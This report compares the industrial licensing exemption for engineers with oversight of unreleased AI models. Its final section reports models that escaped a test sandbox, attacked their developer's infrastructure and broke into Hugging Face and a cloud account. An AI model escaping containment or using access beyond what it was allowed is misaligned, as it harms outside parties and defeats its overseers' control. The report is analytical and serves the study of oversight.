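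In Ontario she is probably exempt too, if the system helps make the company's products. The exception would not cover the steel that holds up the pipes, or a system that only heated the offices. A PE would also have to approve a health and safety review before the altered equipment started up, according to the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION. A consultant could not use the exception, because the plant doesn't belong to her employer. She would need a licence, or a PE who took responsibility for her work, and her firm would need a certificate of authorization to serve the public.

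Mississippi is the hardest of the four to judge. Rerouting a few pipes in an existing system looks like the kind of modification the statute allows. Raising the pressure is more doubtful, because it may take the system beyond what its original designer intended, and the new relief valves have to suit the new pressure. If the original design allowed for the higher pressure, she might be exempt, subject to the safety review. If it didn't, the work looks like original system design and needs a PE. A consultant would not be exempt either way, since the exemption covers only employees and excludes services to third parties. The consultant's firm would need a certificate of authority and a Mississippi PE in a senior role. LegiScan's *House Bill 1208* (2015), a failed bill on public works, reprints that rule.

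Texas would probably exempt the employee. The plant already exists and is closed to the public, so the remaining doubt is whether raising the pressure is a "reasonable" modification, a word the section doesn't define. She could also rely on the products clause, which has no reasonableness requirement, by arguing that the work relates only to producing the company's chemicals. A consultant who did the redesign for the plant from her own firm's office would need a registered firm, a PE in charge and a seal on the final drawings. If the firm instead lent her to the plant, under the exclusive control of the plant's managers, she could do the same redesign without a licence or a seal.

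## What still governs exempt engineering work

The industrial exemption removes only the licence requirement. Other rules and liabilities, which this report calls backstops, still apply to the plant or product. They matter to the comparison with AI because exempting in-house work is much less risky when another rule covers the same danger.

Backstops differ in when they act and what triggers them. A safety review before start-up can prevent an accident. A lawsuit can only follow one, although the prospect of being sued may make a company more careful. Hazard-triggered rules apply when something dangerous is present or under way, such as a ton of chlorine on site, whether or not the company sells anything. Purely in-house work may never trigger a sale-triggered rule, which applies when a product goes to a customer.

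| Backstop | Trigger | What it demands | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety management | Dangerous chemicals above a set quantity | Hazard analysis and review of changes | Mostly before harm |
| Risk Management Program | Listed chemicals at a fixed site | Steps to prevent releases and protect the community | Before and during an accident |
| Offshore well certification | Drilling in federal waters | A PE's certificate for part of the well design | Before harm |
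| Aircraft certification | Flying the aircraft | Certificates, some of them issued by company staff | Before harm |
| Product safety standards | Usually sale | A product that meets the standard | Before harm |
| Product liability | Harm from a defective product, usually one that somebody sold | Compensation | After harm |
| Workers' compensation | Injury at work | Fixed benefits | After harm |
| Neighbours' lawsuits | Injury or damage outside the site | Compensation | After harm |

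### Process safety inside the plant

For the engineer in the plant case, the most important safeguard is probably the federal standard on process safety management, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above a threshold amount. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine, 10,000 for anhydrous ammonia and 100 for phosgene. For many flammable gases and liquids, it is 10,000 pounds. A process includes "any use, storage, manufacturing, handling" of the chemical, so the standard covers a company that makes a chemical and uses all of it itself. Connected vessels count as a single process, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its stock among linked tanks.

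If the engineer's plant is over a threshold, the company must consider the technical basis for any change, its effect on safety and health, and who must authorise it before she makes it. Only a replacement that meets the existing design specification is excused from this step, so the company would have to complete it for a higher working pressure with different relief valves. The company must also update its records of the relief system's design and train the affected workers. Before the chemicals enter the altered system, it must carry out a review to confirm that the construction matches the design and that adequate safety and emergency procedures are in place. Mississippi's exemption requires a safety review in almost the same terms, so that requirement may add little at a plant already covered by the federal standard.

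The standard also requires a process hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong, including failure of the safety controls. The team needs expertise in engineering and in running the process, and must repeat the analysis at least every five years. If an incident causes or could have caused a catastrophic release, the company must begin investigating within 48 hours. The company must also document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". For these practices, OSHA's guidance refers companies to codes from private bodies, including ASME, which supports the industrial exemption.

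None of this requires a licensed engineer. The employer decides who has the necessary expertise, analyses its own hazards and certifies every three years that it has checked its own compliance. It can start up without OSHA's approval. Workers have some influence, because the employer must consult them about the hazard analysis and let them see it. But the standard doesn't replace a PE's enforceable duty to the public.

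A hazard trigger also covers only listed dangers. A high-pressure steam system with no listed chemical falls outside the standard, although it can kill people. So do retail sites, oil and gas drilling, and many flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks. In 2013 an ammonium nitrate explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The chemical was not on OSHA's list then, and it still wasn't in August 2026.

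### Harm beyond the fence

OSHA's standard defines a catastrophic release by the danger to employees. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) companion Risk Management Program also covers danger to people outside the site. According to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026), it requires the owners and operators of "stationary sources", which are fixed sites such as chemical plants, to prevent accidental releases and limit the consequences for the community. Like the OSHA standard, the program applies based on the chemicals at the site, whether or not the company sells them.

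EPA has changed the program's requirements repeatedly, and its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) gives the history. A 2017 rule added requirements for preventing accidents, responding to them and telling the public about risks, but the agency paused its key provisions and most never took effect. The agency withdrew or changed some of them in 2019, restored many in 2024, and proposed to loosen the program again in February 2026. The agency says it aims to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule reduces accidental releases.

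Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) counts 14 areas that the proposal would change, and says that every round of rulemaking has brought substantial litigation. The changes would affect the analysis of safer technologies and alternatives, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In August 2026, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said a final rule was expected by the end of the year. The program has survived these reversals, but a legislature that exempts engineers because federal rules already protect the neighbours can't be sure how much those rules will require in a few years.

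Some backstops take a long time to have any practical effect. Johansson (2026) reports in *EPA Gives More Time for Facility Response Plans* that a Clean Water Act rule requires certain onshore sites to plan for their worst possible spill of hazardous substances if their location means such a spill could cause substantial harm to waters or shorelines. Companies were due to submit these plans by June 2027, but in October 2026 the EPA moved the deadline to June 2030.

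### Licensed engineers for offshore wells

The federal government responded to a 2010 offshore drilling disaster by requiring a licensed engineer. That April, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig that killed 11 workers and began an enormous oil spill. Golden (2018), in *A Tale of Two Paradigms*, writes that the industrial exemption meant the work didn't require PEs, and that involving them might have avoided the catastrophe. Golden, who was running NSPE at the time, doesn't show how a PE would have changed the outcome.

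An emergency rule of October 2010 nevertheless required a PE to certify the design of a well's casing and cementing. Casing is the steel pipe that lines the hole, and the cement around it helps keep oil and gas from escaping. The offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), made the requirement permanent in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012). The bureau noted that earlier rules had not made such certification mandatory.

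Some commenters objected that very few drilling engineers had both a licence and enough expertise. Others worried that the rule would let an electrical engineer approve a well. The bureau kept the requirement and did not limit it to petroleum engineers, but added that the PE must have relevant expertise and experience. It also confirmed that the PE could be the operator's own employee, so the rule requires a licence but not independence from the company, much like NSPE's proposal to put a PE in charge of risky in-house work.

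The bureau was stricter about the blowout preventer, the set of valves that closes a well in an emergency. It required an independent third party to verify that the device could cut through the drill pipe. One commenter objected that prudent operators always did the necessary calculations. The bureau replied that outside verification ensured that "everyone will perform the calculations, not just prudent operators". The same reply applies to the argument that employers can judge their own engineers' competence, because a safety rule also has to cover employers who judge badly.

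The casing and cementing requirement was still in force in July 2026. eCFR's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* requires the PE to take part in the design process and certify that the design suits the expected conditions in the well. The operator submits the signed certificate with its application for a drilling permit. A 2016 rule, which NSPE welcomed, extended certification to later changes. For example, if conditions in the well force the operator to move the casing more than 100 feet from the approved depth, both a PE and the regulator must approve the change. In 2012 BSEE also said that its own engineers would keep reviewing designs and that a PE's certificate would not reduce the operator's responsibility for the well.

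Even if the regulations keep requiring a PE's certificate, the scrutiny it receives depends on the agency that reviews it, and that agency has changed. After the disaster, the government assigned offshore safety and the leasing of oil and gas areas to separate bureaus. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Secretary merged the two into a new Marine Minerals Administration in July 2026, and that former investigators of the earlier system had warned of trouble for safety oversight. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker* records a February 2026 proposal to give operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer.

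### Company staff who certify aircraft

Aviation regulators let some company employees do the government's checking. A manufacturer that keeps a jet for its own use still needs an airworthiness certificate to fly it, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues to confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 allows the agency to delegate such work. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) describes how, in the 1960s, the agency began letting approved engineering staff at repair stations, airlines and manufacturers certify changes to aircraft designs to reduce delays.

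In the current delegation program, designated employees act with the FAA's authority, and those at Boeing work in a separate unit of the company, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Like a licence, this makes an employee responsible to somebody besides her employer, although the employer still pays her. The FAA recognised the problem in 2022, when it made an extension of the program conditional on these employees being able to "act without interference by company officials", according to Air Freight News.

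By then delegation had a poor record at Boeing. The FAA stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. Congress reformed the certification of new aircraft in December 2020. In February 2024 the head of the FAA, Mike Whitaker, acknowledged that the agency's earlier oversight of Boeing "was too hands off".

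Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026. According to FAA (2026), the company and the agency had issued certificates on alternating weeks since September 2025, and production quality findings over eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. This is better evidence than most arguments about self-certification can offer, although Boeing knew that the agency was watching. However, it mainly concerns whether the factory builds each aircraft to the approved design. The two crashes involved a flaw in the design of the flight-control software, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether a manufacturer's employees should help approve designs.

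### Liability after the harm

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product seek compensation from its maker or seller. Bracken's explanation of Florida's exemption relies partly on this law. *Why We Do Not See a Licensed Automobile Engineer?*, a blog post from the licensing-exam preparation company School of PE, argues that quality control and recalls make up for the absence of licensed car designers. Quality control can catch a fault before a car leaves the factory, but a recall begins only after customers have the cars.

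Product liability would probably be little help to anyone hurt in the plant case, because the company sells chemicals, not the pressure system. An injured person might have a product claim against the maker of a defective valve, but usually not one against the company for raising the pressure.

The plant's own workers would normally rely on workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits without requiring proof of fault. In exchange, state laws generally bar them from suing their employer for negligence. This weakens industry's old argument that firms would pay for their engineers' mistakes, because the workers closest to the pressure system usually can't claim full damages from the company that redesigned it.

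Neighbours are in a better legal position because they can sue the company for negligence, and many states also allow claims without proof of negligence when an activity is abnormally dangerous. But they may struggle to prove what caused an explosion inside a plant when the company owns the records. Compensation also works badly when the damage has no clear end. School of PE cites NSPE's Larry Jacobsen, who listed deep-water drilling, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and bioengineered food as fields where the danger from an engineering error can continue indefinitely.

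## What happened when governments tried to end the exemption

Few governments have tried to end the industrial exemption. Massachusetts ended it for risky gas work in December 2018, three and a half months after a fatal accident. Ontario passed a repeal in 2010, postponed it, and cancelled it in 2017. Neither attempt provides much evidence on whether licensing makes engineering safer, and the main economic study of engineering licences covers pay and working hours, not safety.

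### How the Merrimack Valley gas system failed

On 13 September 2018, gas at several times its normal pressure entered homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. The most detailed account is *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. The local gas company, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, was a subsidiary of the utility group NiSource.

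Columbia Gas supplied the area through a low-pressure system, in which the street mains carry gas at the pressure household appliances use, about 0.5 pounds per square inch. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the pressure to that level from about 75 pounds per square inch. Each station had two regulators in series, so that the second could take over if the first failed. Each regulator sensed the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line, and opened further to let in more gas when that pressure fell. Homes on a high-pressure system also have their own regulators, but these homes had none, so the stations were their only protection against excess pressure.

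In 2016 the company laid a new plastic main along South Union Street in Lawrence to replace a cast-iron one. It connected the new main to the system but left the sensing lines of the nearby Winthrop Avenue station attached to the old main. This did no harm while gas could flow between the two mains. City paving restrictions then delayed the rest of the work for more than a year.

Shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, a contractor's crew followed the work plan and closed the valves on a bypass pipe between the two mains, then cut the pipe. This isolated the old main, and its pressure began to fall. Half a mile to the south, both regulators at Winthrop Avenue opened in response. The gas they let in could not reach the pipe whose pressure they were measuring, so they kept opening until they were fully open. The second regulator gave no protection because its sensing line was attached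 to the same abandoned pipe. Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which a single event disables both a device and its backup.

A monitoring centre in Ohio received the first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m., but its staff could only watch the pressure and telephone technicians. A technician shut off the two regulators at about 4:30, but at 5:19 the pressure in one home was still 2.5 pounds per square inch, about five times the normal level. Crews had closed the system's main valves by 7:24.

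An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people went to hospital, including three firefighters. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 residents to evacuate. The company cut off gas to 10,894 customers and took three months to restore service to most of the affected area.

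As in the plant case, nobody outside the company had bought the design. But thousands of households depended on the pipes, so it is harder to argue that a gas utility's in-house engineering doesn't concern the public.

### How the plans passed review

The NTSB found that the crew had followed its instructions, but the instructions omitted the step of moving the sensing lines to the new main before abandoning the old one.

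The field engineer who prepared the plans had joined Columbia Gas in 2014, soon after earning a degree in mechanical engineering, and had about a year's experience when he took on the project. He had no licence and hadn't worked long enough to sit the final examination for one, but he didn't need one because Massachusetts exempted utilities. His training had covered sensing lines and included a 2015 company notice warning that the loss of one might lead to "a catastrophic event". But the precautions in the notice applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the crew was working more than 2,000 feet away.

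The company's electronic maps and station drawings didn't show the sensing lines. Their locations were in paper files at the Lawrence office and in books that technicians kept in their vehicles. The technicians worked for the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the stations. A supervisor there said that staff were no longer supposed to have the old record books, but called them "our bibles" and sometimes found them more current than the new drawings.

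Columbia Gas put its plans through a constructability review, in which staff look for errors and omissions before work begins. Staff signed the forms for this project in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017. The measurement and regulation department's signature was optional on the form, and nobody from that department signed.

Some employees did know about the missing step. In October 2016 the construction leader, who signed all three reviews, e-mailed the measurement and regulation department about "eventually moving the static lines", another name for the sensing lines. The recipient later left the company. NiSource blamed the city for suspending the work and said that almost everyone on the project was replaced during the delay. NTSB concluded that the delay had no impact, because the same plans would have caused the same accident two years earlier. That conclusion is hard to reconcile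 with NTSB's statement elsewhere in its report that the right employees were absent because of the delay and had left no documents for their successors.

The field engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, both licensed engineers, also approved the project. The supervisor held a Massachusetts licence and had first worked for the company in 1984. Neither man was in responsible charge of the work or had to seal the plans. The supervisor told investigators that he didn't look at "every single step of the process" on every project. The director said that he reviewed routine work only at a high level.

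### The recommendations and the Massachusetts law

The board made its first recommendations two months after the accident, before it had finished investigating. NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) recommended that Massachusetts end the licensing exemption for public utility work and require a PE's seal on utilities' engineering drawings. The board also made four urgent recommendations to NiSource, which were to have all relevant departments review its plans and a PE seal them, to complete its records, to assess the risks of every change, and to monitor gas pressure during work on mains, with staff ready to shut the system down.

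Massachusetts responded in under seven weeks. Governor Charlie Baker signed an emergency law on 31 December 2018, and it took effect at once. The law is narrower than the recommendation. It covers natural gas but not other utilities, and a PE must stamp the plans only if the state's Department of Public Utilities determines that the work could pose "a material risk to public safety". The NTSB still accepted the law as a satisfactory response.

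NiSource narrowed its own recommendation in a similar way. It told the board that sealing every routine extension and service line would cause too much delay, so it required a seal only for complex projects. These include projects that change the system's pressure, need a temporary bypass or connect a new distribution main to existing pipes in more than two places. The South Union Street project used a bypass and had already involved twelve such connections, so it would probably have needed a seal. The old exemption covered all gas work, but both the law and the company's rule now distinguish risky work from routine work.

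NSPE, which campaigns against the exemptions, says it spent several weeks in discussions with the board's staff and gave them its position statement. The 2018 recommendations quote the society's case against the exemptions but give no argument for keeping them. The board's support therefore isn't entirely independent of the society's campaign, though the recommendations may still be right.

### Would a seal have caught the error?

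In 2018 NTSB believed that a review by every department, together with a PE's seal, "would likely have identified" the omission. The review alone might have been enough, because it would have brought in the department that maintained the sensing lines. The formal finding in the final report makes a weaker claim, that a stamp "would illustrate" that a qualified professional had approved the plans. NTSB gave the probable cause as weak engineering management and listed inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor, without mentioning licensing in either statement.

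The strongest argument for requiring a seal is that two licensed engineers approved the project under a company procedure that didn't require them to check the plans in detail or take personal responsibility for them. If the supervisor had needed to seal the plans, he would have had to be in responsible charge of the work, and he could have lost his licence for approving something he hadn't properly checked. He would then have had a strong reason to find out what was still attached to the old main. This suggests that the accident is better evidence for the legal duty that comes with a seal than for the licence itself.

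But a PE would have worked from the same incomplete maps, and would have caught the omission only by asking about the sensing lines. Someone with the supervisor's long experience might well have asked, but a PE new to gas distribution might not have, although the profession's code of ethics requires engineers to stay within their competence.

Other measures seem more certain to have worked. The NTSB concluded that a formal risk assessment "would have identified" the error. One example it gave was a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and traces the consequences. A team that asked what would happen if a sensing line lost pressure could have found the answer in the company's 2015 notice. A technician posted at the station could have acted within minutes. In 2018 the NTSB reported that Columbia Gas had required technicians to monitor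 such work until about four years earlier. NiSource denied this, and the NTSB said in its final report that it had found no documents showing that the practice was a general policy.

The danger was also well known. The NTSB had investigated seven earlier accidents, going back to 1969, in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure system. In one of them, a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that had the sensing lines attached. The regulators opened and overpressurised more than 750 customers' service lines, but nobody died.

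Federal rules and a state fine hadn't kept Columbia Gas from overpressurising its pipes again. Its system complied with the federal rules on overpressure protection, which didn't require a pressure regulator at each home on a low-pressure system. The state had fined the company $75,000 over an overpressurisation in Taunton in 2016. After the Merrimack Valley accident, the board asked the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), to require protection that no single error could defeat. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2020, and PHMSA (2023) proposed rules to implement it almost five years after the accident. Requiring an engineer's seal was much quicker, perhaps because it didn't involve replacing any equipment.

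NSPE says that its support for licensing doesn't depend on licensing preventing every accident. A seal would probably have improved the chances of catching this error, but one accident isn't enough to estimate by how much. The investigators examined one set of unsealed plans because it had failed. They had no figures on how often unlicensed reviewers catch such omissions, or how often sealed plans contain them.

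### The other states

In October 2019 the NTSB gave the governors of 31 states 90 days to reply to a request that they require a professional engineer to approve and stamp all future natural gas infrastructure projects (NTSB, 2019). The request went further than the Massachusetts law, which applies only to work that poses a material risk. According to CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, the board complained when it announced the recommendation that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while 31 exempt the design of gas systems from licensing. The comparison shows that the states are inconsistent, but it isn't evidence that licensing makes gas systems safer.

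The number of states with an exemption is uncertain. In April 2021 the NTSB corrected its figure to 34, adding New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin. NSPE counted 16 states that exempt public utilities. NSPE may have counted only laws that mention utilities, whereas the NTSB also counted general exemptions for industry. The NTSB's list is puzzling under either definition, because it omits West Virginia's exemption and includes one for Alaska, which ended its exemption in 1990.

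It is also unclear how many of these states have complied. According to NSPE's *New York Lawmakers Aim to End PE Exemption* (2020), the New York Senate passed a bill in May 2019 to require a PE's seal on gas plans that could pose a material risk to public safety, and legislators were due to reintroduce it in January 2020. The 2021 version of the board's report still described New York as in the process of removing its exemption. Texas, California, Florida, Virginia, Mississippi and South Carolina, all on the board's list, still have broader exemptions for in-house engineers, but they could have complied by changing only their rules on gas.

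The gas industry questioned whether a licence was the right test. APGA (2019), the trade association for publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge and skills should approve drawings that affect safety, but denied that a PE licence was the only way to verify those skills. AGA (2019), another gas association, responded to the recommendations with a paper on the skills and experience needed to design gas systems.

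This is a version of the old argument that employers can judge competence for themselves. The Columbia Gas case counts against it. The director of field engineering told investigators that he relied on the supervisor to assess each engineer's abilities and decide how much oversight the engineer needed. The supervisor was well placed to make that judgment, but an inexperienced engineer's omission still got through three reviews. The associations could fairly reply that the company's review process was at fault, and that a better process wouldn't necessarily need a PE.

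### Ontario's repeal

Ontario included the repeal of its industrial exception in the Open for Business Act of 2010, a large bill meant mainly to reduce regulation, and left the start date to be set later. The repeal wasn't a response to a single disaster. The provincial regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario, supported it, while manufacturers objected to the cost. The government postponed the start in 2013. By 2015 it had decided to keep the exception, as Canadian Consulting Engineer reported at the time, and the Burden Reduction Act of 2017 cancelled the repeal. The exception is still in the Professional Engineers Act.

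Because Ontario's repeal had no fixed starting date, opponents had years to change the government's mind. The Massachusetts law took effect the day the governor signed it, while thousands of people were still recovering from the explosions. It also applied to a few regulated gas companies, which can't move their pipes elsewhere, whereas Ontario's repeal would have affected manufacturers across the province, some of which could threaten to invest somewhere else.

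The threat to move was more credible if the destination was an American state with its own exemption, because a manufacturer that moved to another province would still have faced the stricter rule.

Supporters of the repeal cited workplace injuries, but figures on injuries from machinery in Ontario's factories weren't enough to estimate the benefit of repeal. The regulator would also have needed to know how many of the injuries resulted from bad engineering, as opposed to poor training or a missing guard; how many of the bad designs came from unlicensed engineers; and whether a licensed engineer would have done better.

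The benefit would also have depended on existing checks, such as the health and safety review that a licensed engineer must approve before some altered equipment starts up. Repeal would have brought an engineer in earlier, at the design stage, when problems are cheaper to fix. Because some equipment already gets this review, repeal would probably have prevented fewer injuries than the total number suggests and cost less than requiring a licensed engineer for the first time. The repeal never took effect, so nobody can compare injuries or costs before and after it.

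### What economists have measured

The model that Hur and colleagues use to link stricter licensing with higher pay has *n* identical engineers competing for work, and licensing rules limit *n*. The price of their work falls as the total quantity *Q* rises, according to *P* = 1 − *aQ*. An engineer who does *q* units of work bears a personal cost of *bq* + *cq*², so each extra unit is more burdensome than the last. The price then settles at

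*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(2*c* + *a*) / (*an* + 2*c* + *a*)

As *n* increases, the second term shrinks and the price falls towards *b*. Stricter licensing reduces *n* and so raises pay. But a broad industrial exemption lets unlicensed engineers do much the same work, which keeps the effective number of competitors large, so the model predicts that licensing will then have little effect on pay.

To test the model, Hur and colleagues scored each state's licensing rules on education, experience, examinations and continuing education. The average score rose slightly, from 6.94 in 1995 to 7.25 in 2012. In 2009 Virginia had the lowest score, at 1, while Texas, Pennsylvania and four other states scored 9. The researchers combined the scores with 2001 to 2012 data on civil, electrical and industrial engineers from the American Community Survey, a large government survey.

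They then compared pay in the states with the strictest rules to pay in all other states, first without adjustments. They repeated the comparison controlling for age, education, experience and other personal characteristics, for lasting differences between states, and for national changes from year to year.

| Engineers | Unadjusted pay difference | Adjusted pay difference | Standard error of the adjusted figure |
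|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields | +2.4% | +0.7% | 1.6 points |
| Civil | +1.3% | −0.8% | 2.3 points |
| Electrical | +2.3% | +2.6% | 2.8 points |
| Industrial | +4.2% | −1.4% | 3.4 points |

None of the adjusted differences in pay is statistically distinguishable from zero. For all three fields together, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a pay cut of about 2.4% to a rise of about 3.8%. The result for working hours is similar, with an adjusted increase of 0.9% and a standard error of 0.6 points. Hur and colleagues conclude that the regulation of engineers is "too diffuse" to influence pay or hours.

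The unadjusted figures are probably less precise than they look. The study reports 7.2 million observations, or about 600,000 a year, which is closer to the total number of people working in these fields than to the number a sample survey would reach. It seems to have counted each respondent once for every person that respondent represents. The adjusted figures avoid this problem because they rest on about 600 averages, one for each state in each year.

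One set of results doesn't fit the conclusion that effects are small. When Hur and colleagues looked only at whether a state required the professional examination, they estimated that pay was about 10% lower in states that did, after adjustment. It was about 14% lower for civil engineers and 13% lower for industrial engineers, with no clear effect for electrical engineers. The model predicted an effect in the opposite direction. These results are probably weak evidence of what examinations do, because only Ohio and Arkansas changed their requirement during the period. Anything else that held down engineers' pay in those two states would have produced the same result.

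The study also couldn't identify which engineers held a licence. It measured how strict the rules were in each engineer's state, though most engineers never needed to meet them. Hur and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimates downwards. A large pay rise for the licensed minority could be hard to detect in an average that includes everybody else.

The evidence on entry into the profession is even thinner. According to Hur and colleagues, the share of civil engineers with a licence fell from 44% in 1995 to 31% in 2012, while the shares for electrical and industrial engineers hardly changed. Some of the fall may reflect a change of source rather than stricter rules keeping people out, because the 1995 figure comes from the licensing boards' association and the 2012 figure from a household survey. Examination pass rates range from about 40% in California to more than 80% in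 Idaho, but in the few states with usable data, they had no detectable effect on pay after adjustment.

None of these results measures safety, though some research on other occupations tries to account for the quality of the work. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) uses a model in which licensing restricts the supply of workers but can also increase demand for them by improving their quality. This approach suits a service whose customers can judge its quality, but it would work less well for in-house engineers, because the amount an employer will pay for a licensed engineer needn't reflect the risk to people living nearby.

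A direct study of safety would have to compare accidents, and serious ones are rare. The NTSB lists eight overpressurisations of low-pressure gas systems in about fifty years, including Merrimack Valley. Only that accident and the one in El Paso happened because a company isolated a main with the sensing lines still attached, the kind of error a PE might catch in the plans. In the others, workers made mistakes on site or something damaged the equipment. With two relevant accidents in half a century, Massachusetts could go decades without another whether or not its law works.

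Less serious incidents would be a better measure. NiSource told investigators about four other overpressurisations and a near miss on its network in the fifteen years before the accident, none of which the board had investigated. If state regulators collected reports of such incidents from every gas company, and recorded whether a PE had sealed the plans, they could start to compare sealed and unsealed work without waiting for another disaster.

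## How an unreleased AI model could harm people outside the company

An unreleased AI model can harm people outside the company in less obvious ways than a chemical plant, which endangers its neighbours when gas, fire or debris crosses the fence. A thief could copy the model, an insider could misuse it, or automated agents running it could interfere with other people's computers. It could also pass flaws to later models that the company sells, or speed up the company's research so much that outsiders have little time to prepare for the results.

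The evidence for these routes is uneven. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, but much of the concern about theft, insiders and inherited flaws is still based on predictions.

| Route | How the harm leaves the company | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Somebody copies the model and runs it elsewhere | Projection |
| Insider misuse | An employee or executive turns the model to harmful ends | Projection |
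| Agents acting on outside systems | Agents get past the company's controls | Observed incident and test results |
| Flaws passed to successors | The model helps build a later model that customers use | Projection |
| Faster research that outsiders can't see | Society has less time to prepare for new abilities | Measurements, with much of the evidence withheld |

### What developers keep in-house

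In the first half of 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It is less clear how long such models stay in-house. OpenAI was testing a "highly capable, internal-only research model" in July 2026 and still described it that way in a report published in late August, so it remained unreleased for at least a month. GPT-4's six months is still a better guide to how long a model can stay in-house.

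Kwon and Casper explain that customers usually reach a model through an interface that limits, meters and logs what they do, whereas some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. Some internal setups also let one AI system choose which others to use, with little human oversight. A safety check on a single system may then miss what the systems can do together.

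Agents can also work alone for longer than they could a year ago. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

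These estimates are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. But a company that gives its agents day-long tasks lets them take many more steps between human checks.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

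A trained model is a set of computer files, most of which hold weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer, and the developer can't recall the copy. Keeping a model off the market doesn't remove this danger, because the files still exist. A stolen helpful-only version would be especially dangerous, since the thief wouldn't have to remove any safeguards. But a company can probably guard a model more easily if it runs on fewer machines and serves only a few hundred staff.

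Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or by writing poor instructions. Companies accept weaker safeguards on internal models partly because the users are known employees rather than anonymous customers. This reasoning resembles the argument that employers can judge their own engineers, and it has some force because a company can vet and dismiss its staff. Stix and colleagues propose adding access levels based on need, with security clearances where appropriate.

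Such controls work less well against the people who set them. In one of the two scenarios that Stix and colleagues examine in depth, a company automates its research with AI and gains economic and political power that outsiders don't detect until it threatens democratic institutions. This would require the research to accelerate enormously, the company to keep its advantage secret, and its leaders to abuse that advantage. The scenario is therefore more speculative than an employee misusing a model, but the harm could be far greater.

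### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, and disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

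The models escaped the sandbox, attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The internal-only research model did much of this, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI says nobody intended it and the models were trying to solve the tests they had been given. If so, an unreleased model can harm outsiders even when no employee is malicious and harm is not the model's goal.

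Hugging Face publicly reported the breach a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Later that month, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company.

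Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

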